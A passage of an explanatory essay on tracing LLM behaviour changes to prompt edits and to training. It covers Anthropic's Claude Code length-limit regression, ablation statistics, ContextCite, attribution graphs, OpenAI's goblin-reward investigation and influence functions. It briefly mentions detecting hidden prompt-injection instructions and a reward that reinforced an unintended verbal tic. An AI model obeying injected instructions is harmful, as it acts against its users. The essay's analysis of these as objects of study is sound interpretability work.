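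An exact replay also doesn't explain why the new prompt gives B a probability of 0.7. It shows the result for only one seed, and Beckers's point about Tuesday and Wednesday still applies, because a different seed might have given a different result. In the A and B example, replaying Gumbel noise leaves the output unchanged for seven seeds out of ten, so someone who tried only one seed could easily conclude that the edit had no effect.

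## Tracing a change in outputs to a line of the prompt

In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. One cause was a late change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages. On April 16, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a one-line instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file) and at most 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more.

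Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on April 20.

Two other changes had already confused the picture:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | The model thought less before acting |
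| Bug in clearing old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | After an idle hour, the model lost its earlier reasoning on every turn |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems or easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The length limit can explain little of the decline, because complaints went back to early March and the limit was live for only four days, after engineers had dealt with the other two problems.

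The bug was in effect a prompt edit too, because a model's earlier reasoning is part of the text it receives on the next turn. Nobody could have found the bug by reading the system prompt or removing lines from it. Users could tell from their own records that something had changed, but not what. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, in which Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, a pattern that any of several causes could produce.

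The evidence against the length limit is reasonable but not overwhelming. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will see some drops by chance, though a drop in two models is less likely to be chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs. It also says the line made outputs worse "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't name them.

### How many runs a small drop takes

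Removing parts of a prompt to see which ones affect the output works well when the effects are large. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a model answering a puzzle about workers' productivity. With the full prompt, it answered "1" in all five runs. Removing the requirement to convert the units changed all five answers, mostly to "60". Removing an instruction to report a smaller number than it had calculated changed none, because the model had been ignoring that instruction. Removing the productivity rates changed one answer, but five runs are too few to tell whether the removal caused that change.

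A 3% drop is much harder to detect. Suppose, as an illustration and not as Anthropic's figures, that a model completes 70% of its tasks under the old prompt and 67% under the new one. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If all the runs are independent, the number needed for each version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times 0.30+0.67\times 0.33)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}750$$

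The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only 200 runs per version, the worse prompt would do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time, so weeks of testing could miss such a line.

Testing every line of a 20-line prompt takes about 79,000 runs, covering the full prompt and 20 shortened versions. Even if no line matters, about one of the 20 will seem to matter at the 5% level.

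Giving both versions the same tasks can help, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out. A worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with the same error rates, but it assumes that the tester can read the probability of a correct answer directly from the model. If the tester instead samples one answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions, using the paper's figures for sampling noise. Testers of coding agents usually can't read the probability of success directly, because it depends on thousands of sampled tokens.

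Running each task several times can reduce the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that sampling answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers can therefore help a lot, especially when good test questions are scarce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut. In one of its examples, doing so raises the average score from 67% to 75% without any change to the model or the questions.

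### Lines that matter only together

Even unlimited runs wouldn't rescue one-at-a-time removal if lines interact. In this invented case, two new lines, X and Y, are harmless apart and harmful together:

| Lines in the prompt | Score if X and Y do harm only together | Score if either does all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 70 |
| X only | 70 | 67 |
| Y only | 70 | 67 |
| Both | 67 | 67 |

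In the middle column, removing X from the full prompt restores 3 points, and so does removing Y. These effects add up to 6 points, although the full prompt scored only 3 points lower than the old one. A developer who had tested each line by adding it alone to the old prompt would have found no effect. Something like this may have happened with the length limit, given Anthropic's remark about other prompt changes.

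Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the loss so that the shares add up correctly. Each line's share is its average effect over every order in which someone could add the lines. If X goes in first, it changes nothing, and if it goes in second, it costs 3 points:

$$\phi_X = \tfrac{1}{2}(70-70)+\tfrac{1}{2}(67-70) = -1.5$$

Y also gets −1.5, and the total is the true loss of 3.

But problems with the same shares can need different fixes. In the right-hand column, where the two lines do the same damage, X lowers the score by 3 points if it is added first and has no effect if it is added second, so its share is again −1.5. Here the engineer has to delete both lines to solve the problem, whereas in the earlier case deleting either one is enough. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the engineer needs the table of scores to tell them apart.

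Testing every combination of $k$ lines takes $2^k$ versions, so testers often try only some of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components of a coding agent that used eight of the 16 combinations. The researchers chose the eight so that an interaction between two components couldn't be mistaken for the effect of a single one. With this design, however, some pairs of interactions can't be told apart.

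Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) did test every combination of prompt parts in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, but only for a tiny task. They asked two models to add 3 and 2. Before the question came one of seven instructions or none, and any selection from ten worked examples, five of them wrong, for a total of 8,192 prompts. The separate effects of the parts explained 72% of the variation in one model's scores and 77% in the other's. The scores came from the models' probabilities, not from sampled answers, so most of the remaining variation presumably comes from how the parts interact. Wrong examples reduced both models' performance, but correct ones didn't always help, and helpful-sounding instructions had contradictory effects.

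### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a loan $16,000 smaller would have been approved. This is a counterfactual explanation, a minimal change to the input that would have changed the decision. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapt the method to language models in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They give four reasons why the classical version doesn't work for generated text:

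- A model writes a whole document, so there is no single decision to reverse.
- Most earlier methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but word order matters in a prompt.
- Someone has to decide which pieces to remove and what to put in their place, and the explanation depends on these choices.
- The same prompt can give different outputs, so the output might change even if the prompt doesn't.

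Their solution is to explain how often the outputs have some property, such as being toxic, which avoids the question of what one particular reply would have been under another prompt. The user chooses a classifier for the property, a way to combine its results over many runs, and a threshold. An explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings the combined score below the threshold, where removing only part of the set would not.

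The search works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times and score the outputs. If the score is already below the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
2. Replace each word with underscores in turn, run the prompt again several times, and score the results.
3. Report every word whose removal is enough by itself.
4. Combine the remaining words into sets and test them, starting with the smallest and most promising. Once a set works, skip any larger set that contains it.
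5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The method handles the example of X and Y well if the tester sets a threshold halfway between 67 and 70 and has enough runs. It reports X and Y as two separate explanations when the lines do harm only together, and as a single joint explanation when either line alone does all the harm. The engineer then knows whether to delete one line or both, which was not clear from the Shapley values.

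Goethals and colleagues tried it on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In one test, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labeled their political leaning. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate gave right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" reduced this to zero. For Llama, hiding "RFK" reduced it to three, as did hiding "accusation" and "after" together.

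Ten runs per word is a small sample for a search over ten words. If the headline's true rate were 70% and hiding a word had no effect, each word would still have about a 5% chance of falling below the threshold of five in ten. Across ten words, the chance of at least one false explanation would be 38%. The fall to zero for "Trump" is far too large to be chance. The result for "accusation" and "after" is worth rechecking, because extending the search to pairs of words creates many more chances of a false explanation.

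The researchers got better evidence by testing the words on new headlines. They took the 20 words that had appeared most disproportionately in the explanations and chose 100 unseen headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the figure fell to 31.4%. So the words do influence the model, even if some of the explanations for single headlines were flukes.

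The results for toxicity are less convincing. The team looked for the prompts that most often led to toxic replies, then searched for words that brought the rate below 5% when hidden. For one OLMo prompt with six toxic replies in 100, hiding any of five different words reduced the number to zero or one. All five words may matter, but the drop could also have occurred without hiding any of them, because prompts chosen for a high score tend to score lower the next time. Running the unchanged prompt another 100 times would have helped distinguish these explanations. New prompts built from the explanatory words led to toxic replies 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for those built from any words in the most toxic prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance.

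To explain the effect of a late edit, a tester could limit the removals to the changed lines, which would shorten the search considerably. If no removal changes the behaviour, the cause is probably in the model or in a part of the system that the tester didn't vary, as with the bug in Claude Code.

### Fitting a model to random removals

A cheaper approach doesn't sample new outputs at all. It takes a reply the model has already written and measures how probable that reply would be with parts of the text missing, which takes one pass through the network per version. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind in *ContextCite*. It removes random selections of sentences, calculates the log odds of the original reply each time, and fits a simple formula:

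$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $f(v)$ is the reply's probability, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and $w_i$ is that sentence's score. In the earlier A and B example, a line that raised B's probability from 0.4 to 0.7 would get a score of about 1.25. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one case, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

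ContextCite predicted the effects of removing sentences better than attention weights or gradients did. It can also find prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a document. In more than 95% of the successful attacks tested, it gave the hidden instruction the highest score.

Later methods reduced the computation this takes. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source, partly by substituting a smaller model, and loses some accuracy. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use removals on training examples to learn which of a model's attention heads (the separate units that move information between positions) best predict influence. For a new reply, they combine only those heads' attention weights, which works about as well as running many removals each time. Attention weights therefore seem to be useful evidence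 once somebody has calibrated them against interventions, despite earlier doubts about reading them directly.

The additive formula can't represent interactions. The same kind of formula fitted to the scores for X and Y gives each line −1.5, and its predictions are wrong by 0.75 points for all four versions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) accounts for interactions by fitting decision trees to the results of random removals and extracting the important combinations. Across four datasets, this predicted the models' outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than an additive formula. The trees also kept improving with more data after the additive formula had stopped.

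None of these methods would have been ideal for the length limit, because the limit makes any long reply less probable and so would get a large score whether or not it made the code worse. To explain a fall in quality, testers have to measure quality, which again takes thousands of runs.

### What an edit does inside the model

Removal tests identify a line without explaining how it acts. One way to study its effect inside the model is to measure how much a prompt changes the activations. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) does this for 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring the share of layers in which the similarity between activations with and without a system prompt falls below a set threshold. Prompts that changed more layers tended to have larger effects on behaviour (correlation 0.76). This measure could help a tester decide which edits to examine first, but it doesn't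 identify what changed in those layers.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) offer a more exact description in *Learning without training*. They prove that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer's output as removing the text and changing some weights. Let $a$ be attention's output at one token without the added text, and $a + \delta$ its output with it. The next component, the multilayer perceptron, begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. Now leave the text out and change the matrix by

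$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $a$ gives $Wa + W\delta$, which is what the old matrix gives for $a + \delta$, so all later computation stays the same. The change has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in the input and adds a single direction to the output. LoRA fine-tunes also make low-rank changes.

The weight update that matches a prompt edit is different for every token, so the edit is not just a small temporary fine-tune. Suppose, with single numbers in place of vectors, that $W$ is 2 and an added line moves attention's output from 1 to 1.5 at one token. Changing $W$ to 3 without adding the line has the same effect. If the line moves the output from 1 to 0.5 at another token, $W$ has to become 1 there. A fine-tune gives the model one set of weights for all tokens, and Dherin and colleagues say that no fixed update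 can generally reproduce a prompt exactly. A fixed update can only approximate one by averaging over many tokens.

The proof needs few assumptions, though the vector $a$ must not be zero. The simple formula leaves out the connections that carry each vector past a component unchanged, but a fuller version includes them by adding a second update, to a bias vector. The researchers checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems, not language, and the outputs matched to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and also leaves language models to future work.

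This generality also limits what the result can explain. Any change in a non-zero vector can be rewritten as a rank-one change in the matrix that multiplies it, whether the line in the prompt is helpful, harmful or random letters. The result takes $\delta$ as given, so an investigator still has to find out why the length limit moved attention's output in that direction and why the code then got worse.

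Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, come closer to answering such questions. To build one, researchers replace the model's multilayer perceptrons with a dictionary of readable features, then trace how active features contribute to each other and to one output token. When a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a feature for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

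The graphs include error terms for whatever the dictionary misses, and the original version takes the attention patterns as given. A new instruction in a prompt reaches later tokens through attention, so the graph can show what the instruction's features did once they arrived, but not why the model attended to them. Anthropic's researchers said they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers one token, while a coding session has thousands. Comparing graphs with and without a line of the prompt could explain one odd choice in a session, though probably not a 3% drop over many tasks.

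### Is prompt sensitivity partly an artefact?

All of this assumes that small changes in wording change what models can do. Many studies have found that they do, sometimes dramatically, but Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the effect comes from how researchers score the answers.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. A common scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and takes the most probable as its answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote its own answers and another language model judged them, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The models' ranking also became much more stable.

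*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports this point. It scores several paraphrases of each answer option and uses the best one. This narrows the gap between models' English and Spanish results, so part of the gap came from the wording of the options.

But replacing a rigid scorer with a language model adds a second model that may react to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict on several of ten questions. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that the same judge can also give different verdicts when a prompt is repeated unchanged, so such tests have to separate the effect of rewording from this variation. The objection is weaker against Hua and colleagues, because their judge only had to compare an answer with a known correct one, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

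Those annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark and found that only 73% kept the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 sets of instructions. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. Because the other questions changed verdict at least once, this looks more like evidence that gains and losses cancel out in the average than evidence of stability, which is how the researchers present it. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause the changes.

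Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) defend the older view in *Brittlebench*, whose tests include larger commercial models. They changed prompts in ways that left the right answer the same, and recorded the worst result for each type of change. Typos and other changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 6.5%, and those of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3%. Paraphrases lowered Opus's scores by only 0.4% and the open models' by at most 1.2%, but GPT-5's by 5.7%. They estimate that such changes account for up to half of the variation in a model's results, but they ran each prompt only once, so for models that sample their answers the estimate may include random variation.

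The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, and the models in *Brittlebench*, apart from GPT-5, also handled paraphrases well. Typos are a different kind of edit, and their effect is hard to attribute to scoring.

Prompt sensitivity also appears in measures other than accuracy. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that the template around a question influences a model's logits more than the question does, though logits can change a lot without changing the answer. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from the same table under two similar prompts. Some models gave almost the same list on every run of one prompt but a very different list for the other. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been a reasonable response to the new wording.

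The measured effect of the length limit also depends on how replies were scored. A grader that rewards explanations would mark down a 100-word reply even if its code were as good as a longer reply's, whereas a test that runs the code would not. Anthropic says coding quality fell but doesn't describe how the evaluation with the 3% drop was scored.

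## Tracing a change in outputs to training data, rewards and chance in training

When a habit shows up under many different prompts, investigators can't find its source by removing lines from one of them, so they have to look at the training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search, which began because the company's models kept putting goblins in their metaphors.

### From a verbal tic to a reward

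After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. The timing suggests that something about the new model caused the increases, but the figures don't show what it was.

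The words became more common still with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

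OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. But the link between goblins and the nerdy personality is only a correlation. A model that had picked up goblins from the internet might still mention them mostly when a prompt asks for nerdy playfulness, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI says the system prompt partly explained the pattern.

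In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

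A reward unrelated to creatures would still score outputs that mention them higher in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but a rounded figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 in about one audit in 75. OpenAI singled out this reward because it looked unusual, so the probability of a chance result may be slightly higher.

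Playful answers are more likely to mention goblins, so the audit doesn't show whether the reward responded to the word "goblin" or to the playfulness. Engineers could check by replacing the word with a duller one in finished answers and scoring them again, though OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

For the training, however, it hardly matters which of the two earned the points. Reinforcement learning strengthens whole answers, including words that contributed nothing to the score. In the simplest model of the process, each answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If $P$ is the share of answers that mention goblins, then

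$$\frac{dP}{dt} = P(1-P)\left(\bar r_{\text{goblin}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of answers with and without goblins. The difference between those averages is what drives the word's spread, and it is also what the audit compared. This correlation is therefore much better evidence than the concentration among Nerdy users. It would be better still if OpenAI had published the size of the differences, not just how often they were positive.

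The reward did not directly explain the goblins in responses without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied it only when that prompt was present. The company tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rates had gone from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, for example, the log odds would have risen by about 1.1 in both cases, as one would expect if training had made the words more likely by a similar amount everywhere.

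Still, something else in the same training could have made both curves rise. A direct test, which OpenAI's account doesn't include, would repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and count how often the outputs mention goblins.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop spread the habit further. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often, and engineers then used some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the data contained examples that could feed a loop, but not how much the loop contributed to the habit.

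### Why GPT-5.5 doesn't test the fix

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Because this was an intervention, it is some of the strongest causal evidence in the account, but it tests the effect of the personality's prompt, not the effect of the reward used in training. If Nerdy produced two thirds of the goblin mentions, retiring it would remove many of them even if the reward had never affected the model's weights.

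OpenAI also removed the reward from its training and filtered out training data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it didn't get this fix. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The increase isn't evidence that the fix failed, but it supports one part of OpenAI's explanation, that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

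As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so users can test how removing it changes the outputs.

A proper test needs a model trained entirely after the fix. Even then, fewer mentions of goblins wouldn't show that the reward had caused the earlier ones, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together. Filtering creature words out of the data would probably make them rarer in the outputs, whatever had caused them.

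OpenAI explains the habit using only outputs, rewards and training data. It doesn't say which activations underlie the habit, or whether the reward strengthened a playful character in the way that training on bad advice can strengthen a "toxic persona". The company could remove a likely source of the habit without knowing the internal mechanism, but knowing it would help predict what else the reward had changed.

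### Leaving out one example

Searching training data for "goblin" works because the behaviour involves obvious words. It would fail on the "subliminal" models, which picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Training data attribution is a more general approach that estimates how the outputs would differ if certain examples had been left out.

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is to leave it out and train again. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation, so researchers turned to influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics that estimates the effect without retraining.

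Suppose a model trains on $N$ examples. Let $\ell_k(\theta)$ be its loss on example $k$ when its weights are $\theta$, let $L$ be the average loss over all the examples, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights that make $L$ as small as possible. Let $m(\theta)$ be whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as B's logit minus A's. Leaving out example $k$ then changes $m$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*)$$

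The rightmost term, $\nabla \ell_k$, is the direction in weight space that raises the loss on example $k$ fastest. Removing that example from training lets the weights move that way. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply $L$ curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement large in directions where $L$ is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. Multiplying by $\nabla m$ then converts the movement into a change in the output.

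For instance, suppose a model has one weight, and its loss on each example is half the squared distance between the weight and that example. With the examples 1, 2 and 6, the best weight is their mean, 3, and $H$ is 1. To estimate the effect of leaving out the 6, we calculate $\nabla \ell_k = 3 - 6 = -3$ and divide by $N = 3$, which gives a change of −1 and a predicted weight of 2. The actual best weight is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The prediction is poor because one example out of three is a lot to remove. With a thousand examples, it would be off by only a thousandth of the change.

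The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, but a large network's loss has many low points, and training often stops before reaching one. If $L$ is completely flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded in 2020 that influence functions in deep learning are fragile, because they often failed to predict what happened when researchers left out an example and retrained. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises later work by Bae and colleagues, who found that practical calculations can track a meaningful quantity other than the effect of this retraining. Investigators may therefore still learn something about a model from influence functions.

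### Working backwards through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid both the assumption of a single lowest point and the approximations. They give each training example a weight, normally 1, and calculate exactly how the finished model's output would respond to a tiny change in each weight. The calculation goes through training in reverse:

1. Train the model, keeping enough information to reconstruct every step.
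2. Work out how the output depends on the finished model's weights.
3. Go back one training step, and calculate how much more or less the output would be if each example used in that step had counted slightly more.
4. Repeat this back to the first step, and add up the results for each example.

To predict the effect of leaving out a set of examples, they subtract those examples' totals from the original output.

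They tested this by removing random sets of examples, retraining the model each time, and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, is a rank correlation that is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if the predictions are useless. MAGIC scored 0.97 for Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on three collections of instructions and tested on exam questions, when they removed 1% of the data. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. For a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, MAGIC's scores were also close to 1 for small removals, while the earlier methods scored below 0.4.

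Scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the original training run, and the true effect is nonlinear.

This works well for late fine-tunes because the base model is already fixed, so the investigator has to work back through only the last, relatively short round of training. Attributing one output takes about three to five times as much compute as the training itself. Each further output takes the same amount again, so explaining hundreds of replies takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is a more recent paper in the same line of work.

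Random removals are also a fairly easy test. Someone investigating goblins would want to remove every example that mentions them, which could have a much larger effect than removing the same number at random. The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a small and regular effect. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition without adjustment.

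Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model writes some of its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* examines cases like this, where removing one example changes later ones. If OpenAI could delete the first goblin answer that earned a high reward, the model might then write different answers, leaving engineers with different examples to reuse. A method that treats the data as a fixed list would miss that part of the effect.

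### Chance in training

*Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (Loncour, 2025) lists several reasons why two fine-tunes on the same data can produce different models. Training usually shuffles the examples, switches off random parts of the network to prevent overfitting, and gives any new layers random starting weights. A single random seed normally controls all three.

*f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from several popular attribution methods also vary considerably when only the seed or the order of the data changes. An investigator who runs such a method once may blame a document that would have looked harmless under another seed.

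MAGIC handles chance in training by fixing the seed. It estimates how a particular model would have turned out if the training data had been different but every random choice had stayed the same. This is similar to regenerating a sampled reply with its original random noise.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness as part of what needs explaining. In their view, a dataset $D$ doesn't determine a model but a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one of them. The distributional influence of example $z_k$ is

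$$\Delta\left(m_{\#}\mu_{D}\,\Vert\, m_{\#}\mu_{D\setminus z_k}\right)$$

Here $\mu_D$ is the distribution over trained models, $m_{\#}\mu_D$ is the resulting distribution of the measurement $m$, and $D\setminus z_k$ is the dataset without the example $z_k$. $\Delta$ is any measure of how two distributions differ, such as the difference in their averages or spread.

The choice of $\Delta$ can decide which documents matter. Suppose we fine-tune a model with four seeds, using all the data, and then do the same without document X and without document Y:

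| Training data | Probability of B in the four models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68, 0.70, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Without X | 0.58, 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Without Y | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70 |

If we measure influence by the change in the average, only X has any. But without Y, the result depends heavily on chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same thing in a small regression problem, where the example with the greatest effect on the average prediction was not the one with the greatest effect on the whole distribution.

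They also defend influence functions against the charge of fragility, writing, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." Leaving out one example changes the distribution only slightly, while the seed may change an individual model a great deal, so a prediction that is right on average can still disagree with a single retrained model.

Random variation between seeds can hide the effect of a single document. If B's probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and leaving out one document lowers the average by 0.001, a tester would need about 39,000 training runs with the document and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is impractical for a language model.

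Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions can work when the training loss has no single lowest point. If training goes on long enough and settles into one of many low points, calculations that follow the training step by step converge to the influence function there, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In their regression test, the two had a correlation of about 90% late in training, though their experiments used small networks and simple data. Late fine-tunes are often deliberately short, so they may not meet the theorem's condition of long training.

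### Equally good models with different explanations

Changing the seed can also change the explanation of an output that stays the same. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces, varying only the seed. They kept 100 models whose accuracies, around 95% to 97%, did not differ significantly, and looked at texts that all 100 classified the same way.

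They explained each decision with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers to score how much each word contributed. Explanations from different models had a correlation of only about 0.15 for one short text and 0.42 for another. In one news article, two models relied mainly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third highlighted nouns such as "government" and "European Union", so a reader would think the models had quite different reasons for their decisions.

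Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, measure the problem as a ratio of signal to noise. Let $a_{s,w}$ be the score that the model with seed $s$ gives to word $w$. Then

$$S = \operatorname*{Var}_{w}\Big(\operatorname*{E}_{s}\, a_{s,w}\Big), \qquad N = \operatorname*{E}_{w}\Big(\operatorname*{Var}_{s}\, a_{s,w}\Big), \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{S}{N}$$

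The signal is how much the words' scores, averaged over the models, differ from one another. The noise is how much a typical word's score varies from model to model. For CamemBERT the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.25, so the seed accounted for about four times as much variance as the differences between words. Averaging the explanations of several models divides the noise by the number of models, so it would take four models to make the noise equal to the signal and 40 to make it a tenth of the signal.

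The comparison model was a simple classifier built on 18 linguistic features. Training it always produces the same model, so its explanations contain no noise. They also had more signal, but the classifier was right only 89% of the time. "Signal" is a purely statistical term here, so a method that highlighted the first word of every text would explain nothing despite having plenty of signal and no noise.

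The ratio can also miss disagreement between models. If one model gives two words the scores 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0, both rank the first word higher. Swapping the second word's scores between the models gives 5 and 0 for one, and 1 and 4 for the other. The models now disagree about which word matters more, but the signal and the noise are unchanged. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore prefer to measure how well each explanation correlates with the average one.

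They also found that training only the final classification layers gave much more stable explanations than full fine-tuning. For a 51-word text, the seven highest-scoring words from each of the 100 models trained this way included only ten different words in total, while those from the fully fine-tuned models covered most of the text. So a smaller late change may be easier to explain consistently, at least with this method.

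The instability isn't just a fault in relevance propagation, which always gives the same result for the same model and text. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested the method on sentences whose class depended only on whether they contained "John" or "James". The explanations picked out the name and barely varied between seeds. When the researchers replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the average correlation for that class fell to about 0.7.

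Word scores cannot highlight a missing word. If someone deletes a line from a prompt, scoring the remaining words will not identify the deleted line as the cause of the change.

The kind of task had the largest effect on how stable the explanations were. Explanations for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics differed significantly in stability from those for sorting news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, so there are fewer ways to get the right answer.

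All these language models were small classifiers, and results might differ for large models that write text. Seeds can matter in other kinds of network too. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that, of three image models trained on the same data with different seeds, one gave explanations that matched what they should show, one gave inverted explanations, and one gave none that made sense.

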